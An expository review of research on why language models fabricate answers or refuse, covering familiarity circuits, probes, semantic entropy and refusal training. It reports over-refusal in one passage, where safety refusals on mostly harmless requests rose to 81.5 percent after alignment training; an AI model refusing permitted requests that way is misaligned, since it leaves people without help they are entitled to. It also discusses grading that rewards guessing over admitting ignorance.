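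When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate others labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". Features about Jordan support that answer, as does a general tendency to name a sport when the question contains the word "sport".

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model stopped refusing and named seemingly random sports, including chess. Inhibiting these features for Jordan sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make it refuse to answer about Jordan, although the proposed circuit implies that it should. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part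 of the mechanism.

Refusing by default has an advantage over detecting unfamiliar names, because a detector has to respond to every invented name, including those made of common parts, while a default applies whenever the model doesn't recognise the subject. But the default can't be equally strong in all models. Qwen2.5-7B fabricated most of its answers about invented subjects when Lu and colleagues asked for a short phrase, while Haiku refused to answer about Batkin despite a similar instruction.

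### A familiar name and a missing fact

The default refusal fails when the model recognises the subject but lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

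Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Strongly inhibiting these features for Karpathy eventually made the model refuse, and activating them for Batson made it fabricate an answer. Both men have written papers, so both questions had correct answers. The difference in familiarity was enough to make the model answer for Karpathy and refuse for Batson, although it produced no correct title for either.

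The name "known answer" is therefore misleading, since these features can be active when the model doesn't have the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, and it may only reflect a plausible guess based on the subject. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are a biased sample of those successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often.

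The toy model from earlier shows why such a circuit is useful and where it fails. With a fixed score of 1 for refusal, the model refused to answer about the invented musician but also about the obscure trumpeter, even though its map had the right instrument for him. Suppose the score for refusal is instead 1 − f, where f measures how familiar the subject is on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Subject | Familiarity | Score for refusal | Best instrument | Output |
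|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn Gould | 1 | 0 | piano, 2.1 | piano (correct) |
| Obscure trumpeter | 0.5 | 0.5 | trumpet, 0.6 | trumpet (correct) |
| Invented musician | 0 | 1 | piano, 0.4 | refusal (correct) |
| Famous person whose instrument the model lacks | 1 | 0 | piano, 0.4 | piano (fabricated) |

Familiarity is a good guide in the first three cases because a model usually has more facts about familiar subjects. In the last case, the subject's state contains no more information about an instrument than the invented musician's does. The model answers anyway because the refusal score doesn't depend on the instrument.

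If recognising a subject suppresses refusal, fabrication should often be most common for subjects that are only partly familiar to the model. Suppose a model answers 10 percent of questions about unfamiliar subjects and gets none of them right. It answers 80 percent of questions about partly familiar subjects, with 40 percent of those answers correct, and 98 percent of questions about famous subjects, with 95 percent correct. The share of all questions it answers wrongly is then 10 percent for unfamiliar subjects, 48 percent for partly familiar ones and 5 percent for famous ones. Errors peak in the middle only if the model starts answering questions about a subject before it can answer them accurately. A model that rarely refuses would give the most wrong answers about unfamiliar subjects.

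There is some evidence that models seldom refuse when they lack a fact about a real subject. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, includes results from the HalluLens benchmark. On questions about real subjects, the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters gave wrong answers 54 to 72 percent of the time and refused only 9 to 19 percent of the time. This fits the prediction that recognising a subject suppresses refusal, but the benchmark doesn't measure which subjects the models recognise, so recognition may not be the reason they seldom refused.

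A general reluctance to refuse doesn't explain the low refusal rates. *Apertus 1.5* reports that safety refusals on a set of mostly harmless requests rose from 3.6 to 81.5 percent in the smaller model during alignment training. So a model can become very likely to refuse requests that look harmful and still give wrong answers, instead of refusing, to most factual questions it can't answer correctly.

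### Replications and failures to replicate

Later studies have found a familiarity signal more consistently than they have found that it affects refusal. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with questions about Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The dataset has 1,200 real subjects, divided into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. A probe on the last token of the question could distinguish real subjects from invented ones in all four model families.

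In the models with extra training on Polish text, the probe's score also rose with the subject's popularity. The average rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Brzezinka compared two of the Polish models with the models they were built from. The extra training had raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Familiarity therefore seems to come in degrees, and training on more text about the subjects probably strengthens it.

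Only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, refused questions on its own. Steering it along a single familiarity direction raised its refusal rate from 24 to 100 percent for well-known subjects and lowered the rate from 73 percent to zero for unknown ones. The evidence that making a subject seem familiar can prevent refusal is stronger here than in the Gemma 2 experiments.

However, familiarity didn't explain every refusal in the same model. Gemma-4-12B refused to answer questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those with low familiarity scores. For obscure and invented athletes, the score barely predicted which questions the model would refuse, although later layers did contain information about which ones it would refuse. When a subject is unfamiliar, something other than this measure of familiarity seems to determine whether the model answers.

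Qwen3-14B could also distinguish real subjects from invented ones internally, but instead of refusing, it confidently made up answers to questions about obscure Polish subjects. Even for the most popular tenth of subjects, only 16 percent of its answers were correct. Brzezinka concludes that recognising a subject is separate from the policy of refusing when the subject is unfamiliar.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) failed to replicate Ferrando and colleagues' results in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model where those results were clearest. They asked it 50 questions about invented subjects and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. One sparse autoencoder latent in layer 22 was active for 88 percent of the invented subjects and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times didn't change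 how often the model refused.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Ferrando and colleagues chose latents that worked across four types of subject, and the most general ones were in the middle layers. Layer 22 comes after the heads in layers 18 and 20 that extract attributes, so amplifying a latent there can't change what those heads have already extracted. Multiplying a latent also does nothing when its activation is zero, whereas Ferrando and colleagues added a large fixed vector. The failure shows that a latent can detect unfamiliar names very well without controlling refusal.

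Galeone and colleagues also found that Gemma refused 40 percent of questions about obviously invented names, such as the country Karvistan, but only 13 percent of questions about more plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. This is what we would expect if refusal depends on how unfamiliar the subject looks, although each group had only 30 questions and the groups differed in more than the names.

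The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes an informal test in which the model, prompted in Arabic, placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the features for recognising the subject still affected this wrong answer, so these features can apparently influence an answer even when the model has the fact wrong.

Refusal may not be the default in all models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. For each question, they compared the highest-scoring token that could begin an answer with the highest-scoring token that could begin a refusal. The answer token scored at least as high as the refusal token on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. Components that promoted answering tended to act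 in earlier layers, while those that promoted refusal acted later and often too weakly to change the outcome.

In Haiku, by contrast, refusal is the default. But Nguyen and colleagues classified components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, and this method would miss a push towards refusal that is equally strong for every question. Their questions also mostly test whether the model detects missing information, not whether it recognises a name. The study therefore doesn't rule out a default refusal, though it does suggest that the Haiku circuit doesn't fully explain what determines whether models answer.

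### Recognition across 36 models

In a larger study, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) measured how widely models recognise a subject by asking 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools and other subjects. Each prompt named the subject, added a short description such as a person's job and field, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it didn't recognise the subject. A second language model then judged whether the response contained a specific, correct fact that nobody could have guessed from the prompt.

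A subject's NameRank is the share of models that recognise it. It is about 0.12 for gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad and 0.87 for open-source software projects. For invented people it is at most 0.02, so fluent guesses rarely count as recognition. Differences between subjects explain 56 percent of the variation in whether a model recognises a subject, compared with 9 percent for differences between models.

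NameRank doesn't measure how often models refuse, because it counts both refusals and fabrications as failures to recognise the subject. A model usually responds "unknown" when asked about an olympiad medallist, but some models make up a description instead. Li and Shi treat differences in how models refuse as noise and average over all 36 models to reduce it. The study measures only responses, so it can't show whether the models that fabricate have a familiarity signal.

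All 36 models had explicit permission to refuse, so permission alone doesn't always prevent fabrication, although it did for Qwen2.5-7B in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The NameRank prompt may make refusal harder, because it describes the subject as real and asks for about 150 words. A job title and a field are also enough material for a plausible biography.

In a separate test, Li and Shi asked models whether they knew a subject. They concluded that the answers reflect what the training text makes likely for such a subject, not the model's knowledge of it.

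## Whether models represent uncertainty about a single fact

Familiarity can't show that a model lacks one fact about a famous person, but something else in the hidden state might. In the toy model, the low score for the best instrument does this. Researchers have looked for an equivalent in real models mainly by predicting either whether an answer will be right or whether the model would give the same answer again.

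### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the model learned to estimate about two thirds. It produced the estimate at the last token of the prompt, before any answer. Training adjusted all of the model's weights, so P(IK) isn't strictly a probe.

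The usual score for such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. After training on trivia alone, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on a story completion task. Training on several tasks raised the story completion score to 0.85.

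These scores could be high because some questions are hard for every model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using 650 questions that only model A answered correctly and 826 that only model B did. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on its own questions and 0.41 on B's. Model B's was 0.48 on its own and 0.41 on A's. The estimates therefore contain some information about the particular model, but a good measure of what each model knows would show a much larger gap than 0.05 to 0.07.

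Later studies mostly left the model unchanged and trained a probe on its hidden states. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) did this for base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On trivia, a probe on the last token of the question scored 0.76 for the Mistral chat model and 0.77 for the Llama one. A probe on the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, scored 0.85 and 0.83. The scores from the question token matter more for refusal, because a model usually has to start refusing before it has written an answer.

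Trivia questions mix famous subjects with obscure ones, so a detector can score well by picking up on whether the model recognises the subject. These scores therefore don't show that a hidden state indicates when a model recognises a subject but lacks a particular fact about it.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers and group those that mean the same. A second language model judges whether two answers imply each other, and those that do go in the same group. The simplest version then computes the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the model's answers in each group. Lu and colleagues used the same formula for a relation's correct answers.

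Suppose a model answers ten times which instrument an obscure musician played. It answers "piano" four times, "he was a pianist" twice, "violin" twice, "cello" once and "organ" once. The first two answers mean the same, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1:

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 1.09

This is about as much uncertainty as three equally common answers would give. Counting the two ways of naming the piano as different answers would raise the result to 1.47, because it would then include uncertainty about the wording as well as the fact. With ten answers, the result ranges from 0, when all of them are "piano", to 2.30, when each names a different instrument.

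Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained to predict correctness from the final hidden state. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random sample could have given a different answer. For example, Llama 2 Chat 70B described a different function each time it was asked what a little-known protein does. They say their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

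### Reading semantic entropy from a single run

Semantic entropy takes ten samples to compute, but a refusal has to come from a single run. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether the uncertainty is already present in that run. They computed semantic entropy for many questions, labelled each value high or low, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from one hidden state. The probe can be trained without knowing the correct answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

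The probes scored between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, when given the hidden state near the end of a short answer. They scored only slightly lower when given the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had produced anything. A model's hidden state therefore contains information about how much its answers would vary, and this information is present early enough to affect whether the model answers.

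A further experiment makes familiarity a less likely explanation. Kossen and colleagues tested a probe for Llama 2 7B on trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data had included no such passages. Because the questions were the same in both conditions, the probe must have responded to something besides how well known their subjects were. It may have detected that the answer was available, or perhaps just that the prompt contained a relevant passage.

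Semantic entropy probes also transfer better to new datasets than probes for correctness. When Kossen and colleagues trained both kinds on some datasets and tested them on another, the semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers better, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). The two kinds did about equally well on the datasets they were trained on. One possible reason is that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. Probes for correctness may also learn which topics a model usually gets wrong in one dataset, which helps little in another.

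### Fabrications that draw on the subject

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states show whether a model is recalling information about the subject of a question, not whether that information is true. Barack Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. It draws on its representation of Obama for either answer. When a model has learned almost nothing about a person, it may name a city unconnected to them.

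One study tested the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 questions from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. It sorted the wrong answers by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated wrong answers and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's figures were similar.

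Most fabrications are unassociated, but associated ones are more common for famous people. Among the least popular subjects, by Wikipedia page views, 94 percent of Llama's answers were unassociated fabrications and 1 percent were associated ones. Among the most popular, 34 percent were unassociated and 14 percent were associated, so associated fabrications made up nearly a third of the errors about well-known people.

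Llama produced associated fabrications in almost the same way as it recalled correct answers. The subject states were about as large, and attention carried as much information from the subject to the last position. With unassociated fabrications, the subject states were up to about 5 percent smaller and less information reached the last position, so the last-position states for different people stayed more alike. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for both correct answers and associated fabrications.

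Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the answers. They classed fabrications as associated when blocking attention to the subject had a large effect, so strong attention from the subject was expected in those cases. They acknowledge this, but point out that changing the subject states or the last-position states directly gives the same pattern.

They then measured how well several signals separate each kind of fabrication from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama, as reported in the revised version, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*:

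| Signal | Associated fabrications | Unassociated fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last-position state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal detects unassociated fabrications well and associated ones poorly. For Mistral, the probe on the last-position state scored 0.63 and 0.92.

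Page views alone score 0.87 on unassociated fabrications, and the best probe scores 0.93, so most of what the probes achieve there could come from detecting unfamiliar people. On associated fabrications, page views are useless, but the probe on the last-position state still scores 0.69, with a 95 percent interval from 0.66 to 0.72. That shows some signal, though it is too weak to rely on. In the first version of their paper, Cheang and colleagues conclude that language models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states", which is too strong. In the revised version, they claim that hidden states mainly reflect recall, which fits the numbers better.

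Cheang and colleagues may also not have used the best possible probes. They read the state at the last position in the last layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found that middle to later layers often worked best and that the signal was strongest in the answer itself.

### Why refusal training does not carry over

If two kinds of fabrication look different inside the model, training it to refuse one kind may not teach it to refuse the other. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 fabrications of one kind, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers they should keep giving. They then tested the models on 200 new questions of each type.

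After training on unassociated fabrications, Llama refused 82 percent of new questions that had led to fabrications of that kind. It refused only 28 percent of questions that had led to associated fabrications, and 29.5 percent of those it had previously answered correctly. So the training made Llama no better at telling associated fabrications from correct answers, and its refusals of questions that had led to associated fabrications look like a general increase in refusing. After training on associated fabrications instead, Llama refused 33 percent of new questions that had led to associated fabrications and 23.5 percent of those that had led to unassociated ones.

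Unassociated fabrications form a cluster in the hidden states, which may explain why a rule that the model learns from some of them also covers new ones. Associated fabrications are spread out among the correct answers, each in a place that depends on its subject. The model can learn to refuse particular questions about Obama, but this may not give it a common feature that it can use for questions about other people.

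### Uncertain answers and wrong answers

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they measure different things. Semantic entropy measures whether a model would give different answers to the same question. Cheang and colleagues ask whether an answer the model recalled from the subject is true. If a model gives the same wrong answer, "Chicago", ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0. A probe that predicts semantic entropy perfectly would correctly indicate that the model is not uncertain, even though the answer is false.

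Such stable errors are common enough to matter, though estimates differ widely between settings. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave the same answer in all ten samples for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on a question-answering dataset. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers to a question agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of questions with unanimous answers.

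*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looks only at answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95 percent. Agreement between samples barely predicted whether these answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.54 for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 0.52 for a Qwen model with 8 billion. The entropy of the next-token probabilities in the final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. Even when one token has nearly all of the probability, the distribution of the rest contains some information about whether the answer is right. These scores are close to the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues obtained for associated fabrications, which suggests that confident errors can be detected, but not reliably.

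*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more favourable result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored 0.58, while probes on hidden states scored between 0.77 and 0.92. This is some of the strongest evidence that a hidden state can reveal an error that the model would repeat with confidence. But a probe could learn to recognise questions that invite misconceptions without detecting anything about the particular fact.

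Some wrong associations are so strong that several models share them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight model settings on 2,925 questions in which a prominent but wrong candidate competes with the right one. At least one setting failed on each of 1,489 questions, but all eight failed on only ten, mostly about education, awards and offices. The models made more errors when they lacked the fact that rules out the wrong candidate than when they lacked the fact that supports the right one. If this also holds for simple questions, a model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace does have information about him, but it has a strong association with Chicago and nothing to suppress it.

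A stable error doesn't always mean that the model has learned something false. To check, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) asks trivia questions again without the accompanying text. If the model then strongly favours the right answer, the text caused the error.

### What else a probe can read

A correctness probe can rely on the topic of the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history but has learned about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has learned to recognise history questions will predict an error about Lincoln, even though the model would answer correctly. Dates and question format can provide similar shortcuts.

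Semantic entropy has the same problem, because its maximum depends on the number of possible answers. The maximum is log 2, or about 0.69, for two answers and about 4.6 for a hundred. Kossen and colleagues noticed that their probe for Llama 2 7B did suspiciously well on a biomedical dataset, even in early layers. That dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, and recognising them was probably enough to predict low entropy.

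All four relations studied by Cheang and colleagues have a very large number of possible answers, so a model with no information about the subject spreads its guesses widely. A musician's instrument has far fewer possible answers. If a shared linear map also supplies "piano" as a default, a model could answer "piano" for most unfamiliar musicians, with little variation between samples. These fabrications would be unassociated in the sense used by Cheang and colleagues, but they might lack the high entropy that made such fabrications easy to detect for fathers and dates. Testing the same method on instruments and sports would settle this.

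### Transfer between datasets

A probe that relies on a shortcut should fail on a dataset where the shortcut doesn't work. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on each of three datasets, tested them unchanged on the other two, and compared their accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common label. The Llama probes beat this baseline by an average of 18.9 points on the dataset used for training and 15.2 points on the others. The Gemma and Qwen probes fell below the baseline on average when tested on the other datasets.

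The Llama result is the best recent evidence for a correctness signal that doesn't depend on one dataset, but the Gemma result shows most clearly why we shouldn't assume other models have one. The paper links the difference to Llama 3's training, which included a stage for factuality and refusal. The reports on the other two models don't describe such a stage. With only three models to compare, this explanation is just a plausible guess.

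Probes for the truth of a statement can transfer even better. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a 2023 result by Marks and Tegmark, who trained probes on statements about cities and tested them on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes were 96 and 99 percent accurate. A classifier that uses only the wording stays at 50 percent, so the wording can't explain the transfer. Transfer also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from layers 4 to 10 that separated true from false simple statements almost perfectly classified negated ones backwards. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

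How well a probe transfers also depends on the kind of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transfer well between five types of truth, but probes trained on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistake, do not transfer to those five. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on each, so a general direction exists, but a probe trained on a narrow set may miss it.

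But these truth probes are applied to statements that already contain an answer. To judge that "Edmund Neupert played the piano" is true, a model has to recognise that the name and the instrument go together, whereas to refuse in time it needs an internal signal that it has no answer before it names an instrument. High accuracy at judging statements is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has that signal.

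Even a probe that predicts correctness may partly track the answer the model is committed to. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B and applied it unchanged after the user's next message. The probe's output tracked the answer the model kept.

### Consistency across paraphrases

Sampling repeats a question in the same words, so it can miss that the answer depends on how the question is phrased. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) asks for each fact in five wordings and measures confidence as the share that give the same answer. If four wordings produce "piano" and one produces "violin", the confidence in "piano" is 0.8.

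This is the most direct measure of whether a model's answer is stable in the everyday sense, but it assumes the wordings ask the same thing. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), machine-written paraphrases typically scored between 0.61 and 0.87 for similarity in meaning to their originals, where 1 means identical. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases needn't receive equal probabilities, because they often carry slightly different information. For example, knowing how to play chess isn't quite the same as being able to play it. Some of the inconsistency researchers measure may therefore be a correct response to a changed question.

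*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports the highest stability figures. Across 24 scenarios, estimates stayed within a preset margin after rewording in 93.8 percent of cases in one test and 100 percent in the other, but the scenarios didn't test recall of facts. By contrast, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording and wrongly in an equivalent one. In such cases the model probably has the fact but doesn't retrieve it reliably, so inconsistency doesn't prove that a fact is missing.

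Consistent answers don't prove that a model represents a fact either. A model that answers "piano" for every unfamiliar musician will do so in all five wordings and get a confidence of 1. So will a model that always says Obama was born in Chicago. Comparing answers for several musicians would reveal the first error, because the model would keep naming the same instrument. The second error is specific to Obama, so finding it would require checking the answer against an outside source.

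## How refusal is learned and where it appears in the hidden state

Even if a hidden state contains a sign that the model lacks a fact, the model still has to learn to refuse. Pretraining does little to teach this, because it trains the model to predict how existing text continues, and people who write about a musician usually know what he played. After "Edmund Neupert played the", real text almost always continues with an instrument, so a model that put much of its probability on "I don't know" would predict the text badly.

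### Why a pretrained model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. They compare producing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Let V be a set of true statements and E a set of plausible false ones. Half of the time the judge sees a true statement from the training text, and half of the time a random false one. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Then:

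model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so the model's total probability of producing accepted falsehoods is at least their share of all false statements. If the judge rejects true statements that make up 30 percent of the training text, a model that matches the text must put about 30 percent of its probability on rejected statements. The true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements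 each make up half of what the judge is given.

For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong half of the time. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, and the model's actual error rate is also 99.7 percent.

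Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate for such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the training text, because that share is a standard estimate of how much a sample leaves out. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The argument applies more strongly to fathers and CEOs than to instruments, which follow enough of a pattern that a guess of "piano" is often right.

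The result doesn't mean every language model has to fabricate. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is useless for predicting text.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers can teach a model to refuse in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages refusal. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and a refusal scores none, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

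If a wrong answer loses c points instead, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50 percent for a one-point penalty and 75 percent for a three-point penalty. A model with a 40 percent chance of correctly naming an obscure musician's instrument should guess under the usual grading but refuse if errors lose a point. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising refusals, because a few separate hallucination tests wouldn't outweigh those benchmarks. They also published the argument in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

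The incentive to guess is real, but how much fabrication it explains is less clear. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. This could happen because the model has learned to guess or because it has no usable sign that the date is missing. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B stopped fabricating answers about invented subjects once Lu and colleagues gave it permission to refuse.

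### How developers train models to refuse

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse factual questions that it repeatedly answers wrongly. The developers have Llama 3 write a factual question about a passage from the pretraining text, then answer it several times. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which the developers use as the training example for that question. The aim is for the model to "know what it knows", not to teach it new facts.

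This procedure selects questions that the model answers wrongly, whether or not its answers vary. The model is trained to refuse a question about someone's father if it names five different men, and also if it names the same wrong man five times. The training data can therefore include the stable errors that semantic entropy misses. But Cheang and colleagues found that training on such errors barely carried over to new ones, so including them may not help much.

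The questions also come from text the model has already seen, so their subjects are real. Ideally, the model would learn to detect that it lacks the particular fact. But it could also get most of the training examples right by learning a cruder rule, such as refusing questions about fathers or obscure people. The procedure doesn't determine which the model learns.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes that Google's reports on Gemma describe no such procedure. It is therefore hard to tell which questions Google used to train Gemma 2 to refuse, or whether it chose them based on what the model knew.

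Models with similar abilities can differ widely in how often they refuse. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, measures a model's hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists 2026 rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. So when GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, it refused at most 14 percent of the time, compared with up to 64 percent for Claude.

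These figures are second-hand, and the website's calculation from them is wrong. It divides the 86 percent rate by the 57 percent accuracy to get 1.51 wrong answers from GPT-5.5 for every right one. The two percentages can't both be shares of all questions, since they add up to more than 100. If the accuracy is right, the model gives about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

### A refusal signal in three small models

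Vladimir Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions for testing whether a hidden state shows that a model is about to refuse. The questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Well-known facts are the subject of 143 questions, and 153 ask about obscure facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968. The other 488 ask about events after the models' training cutoff.

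Without the obscure questions, most of the model's failures would concern recent events, and a probe that only detects a recent year could seem to detect missing knowledge.

Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which each answered 30 to 32 percent of the questions correctly. Qwen answered 235 questions correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. For each model, Kazei trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse or answer incorrectly.

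The final-layer state at this position determines the first word of the response, so a probe should find some difference between the two. To check whether the hidden state adds information beyond the question itself, Kazei also trained four classifiers without access to it. One used the words of the question, another used features such as its length and the year it mentions, and two added labels for the topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen, the probe was right 89.4 percent of the time and the best of these classifiers 82.0 percent, a margin of 7.4 percentage points. The margin was 16.3 points for Gemma. For Llama it was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test runs.

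Llama may have a refusal signal despite its small margin. It refused 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it failed to answer (97.5 percent), so the year in the question was probably enough to predict most refusals. On the PopQA and TriviaQA datasets, a refusal probe for Llama beat the text classifiers by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

### Uncertainty or a recent date

All 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after the cutoff. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions, though it got 102 of them wrong. Nearly every question about a recent event mentions a year, and most of the refusals start with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Qwen may therefore have learned to refuse when a question mentions a recent date, whether or not it is uncertain about the fact.

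Results on PopQA, which asks about subjects of varying popularity, support this explanation. Qwen refused only 1.7 percent of the questions, while Llama refused 62.9 percent, so a recent date can't be the main trigger for Llama's refusals. We would expect this difference if Llama's training on its own mistakes taught it to refuse old but obscure facts, although the models differ in many other ways.

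A date can't fully explain Qwen's behaviour either, because Qwen still gave 246 wrong answers to questions about recent events. On recent-event questions alone, the probe separated refusals from wrong answers 87.0 percent of the time, 9.6 points better than the best text classifier. Something in the hidden state therefore distinguishes the questions Qwen refuses from those it makes up answers to. It could be uncertainty about the fact or a property of the question that the four classifiers missed.

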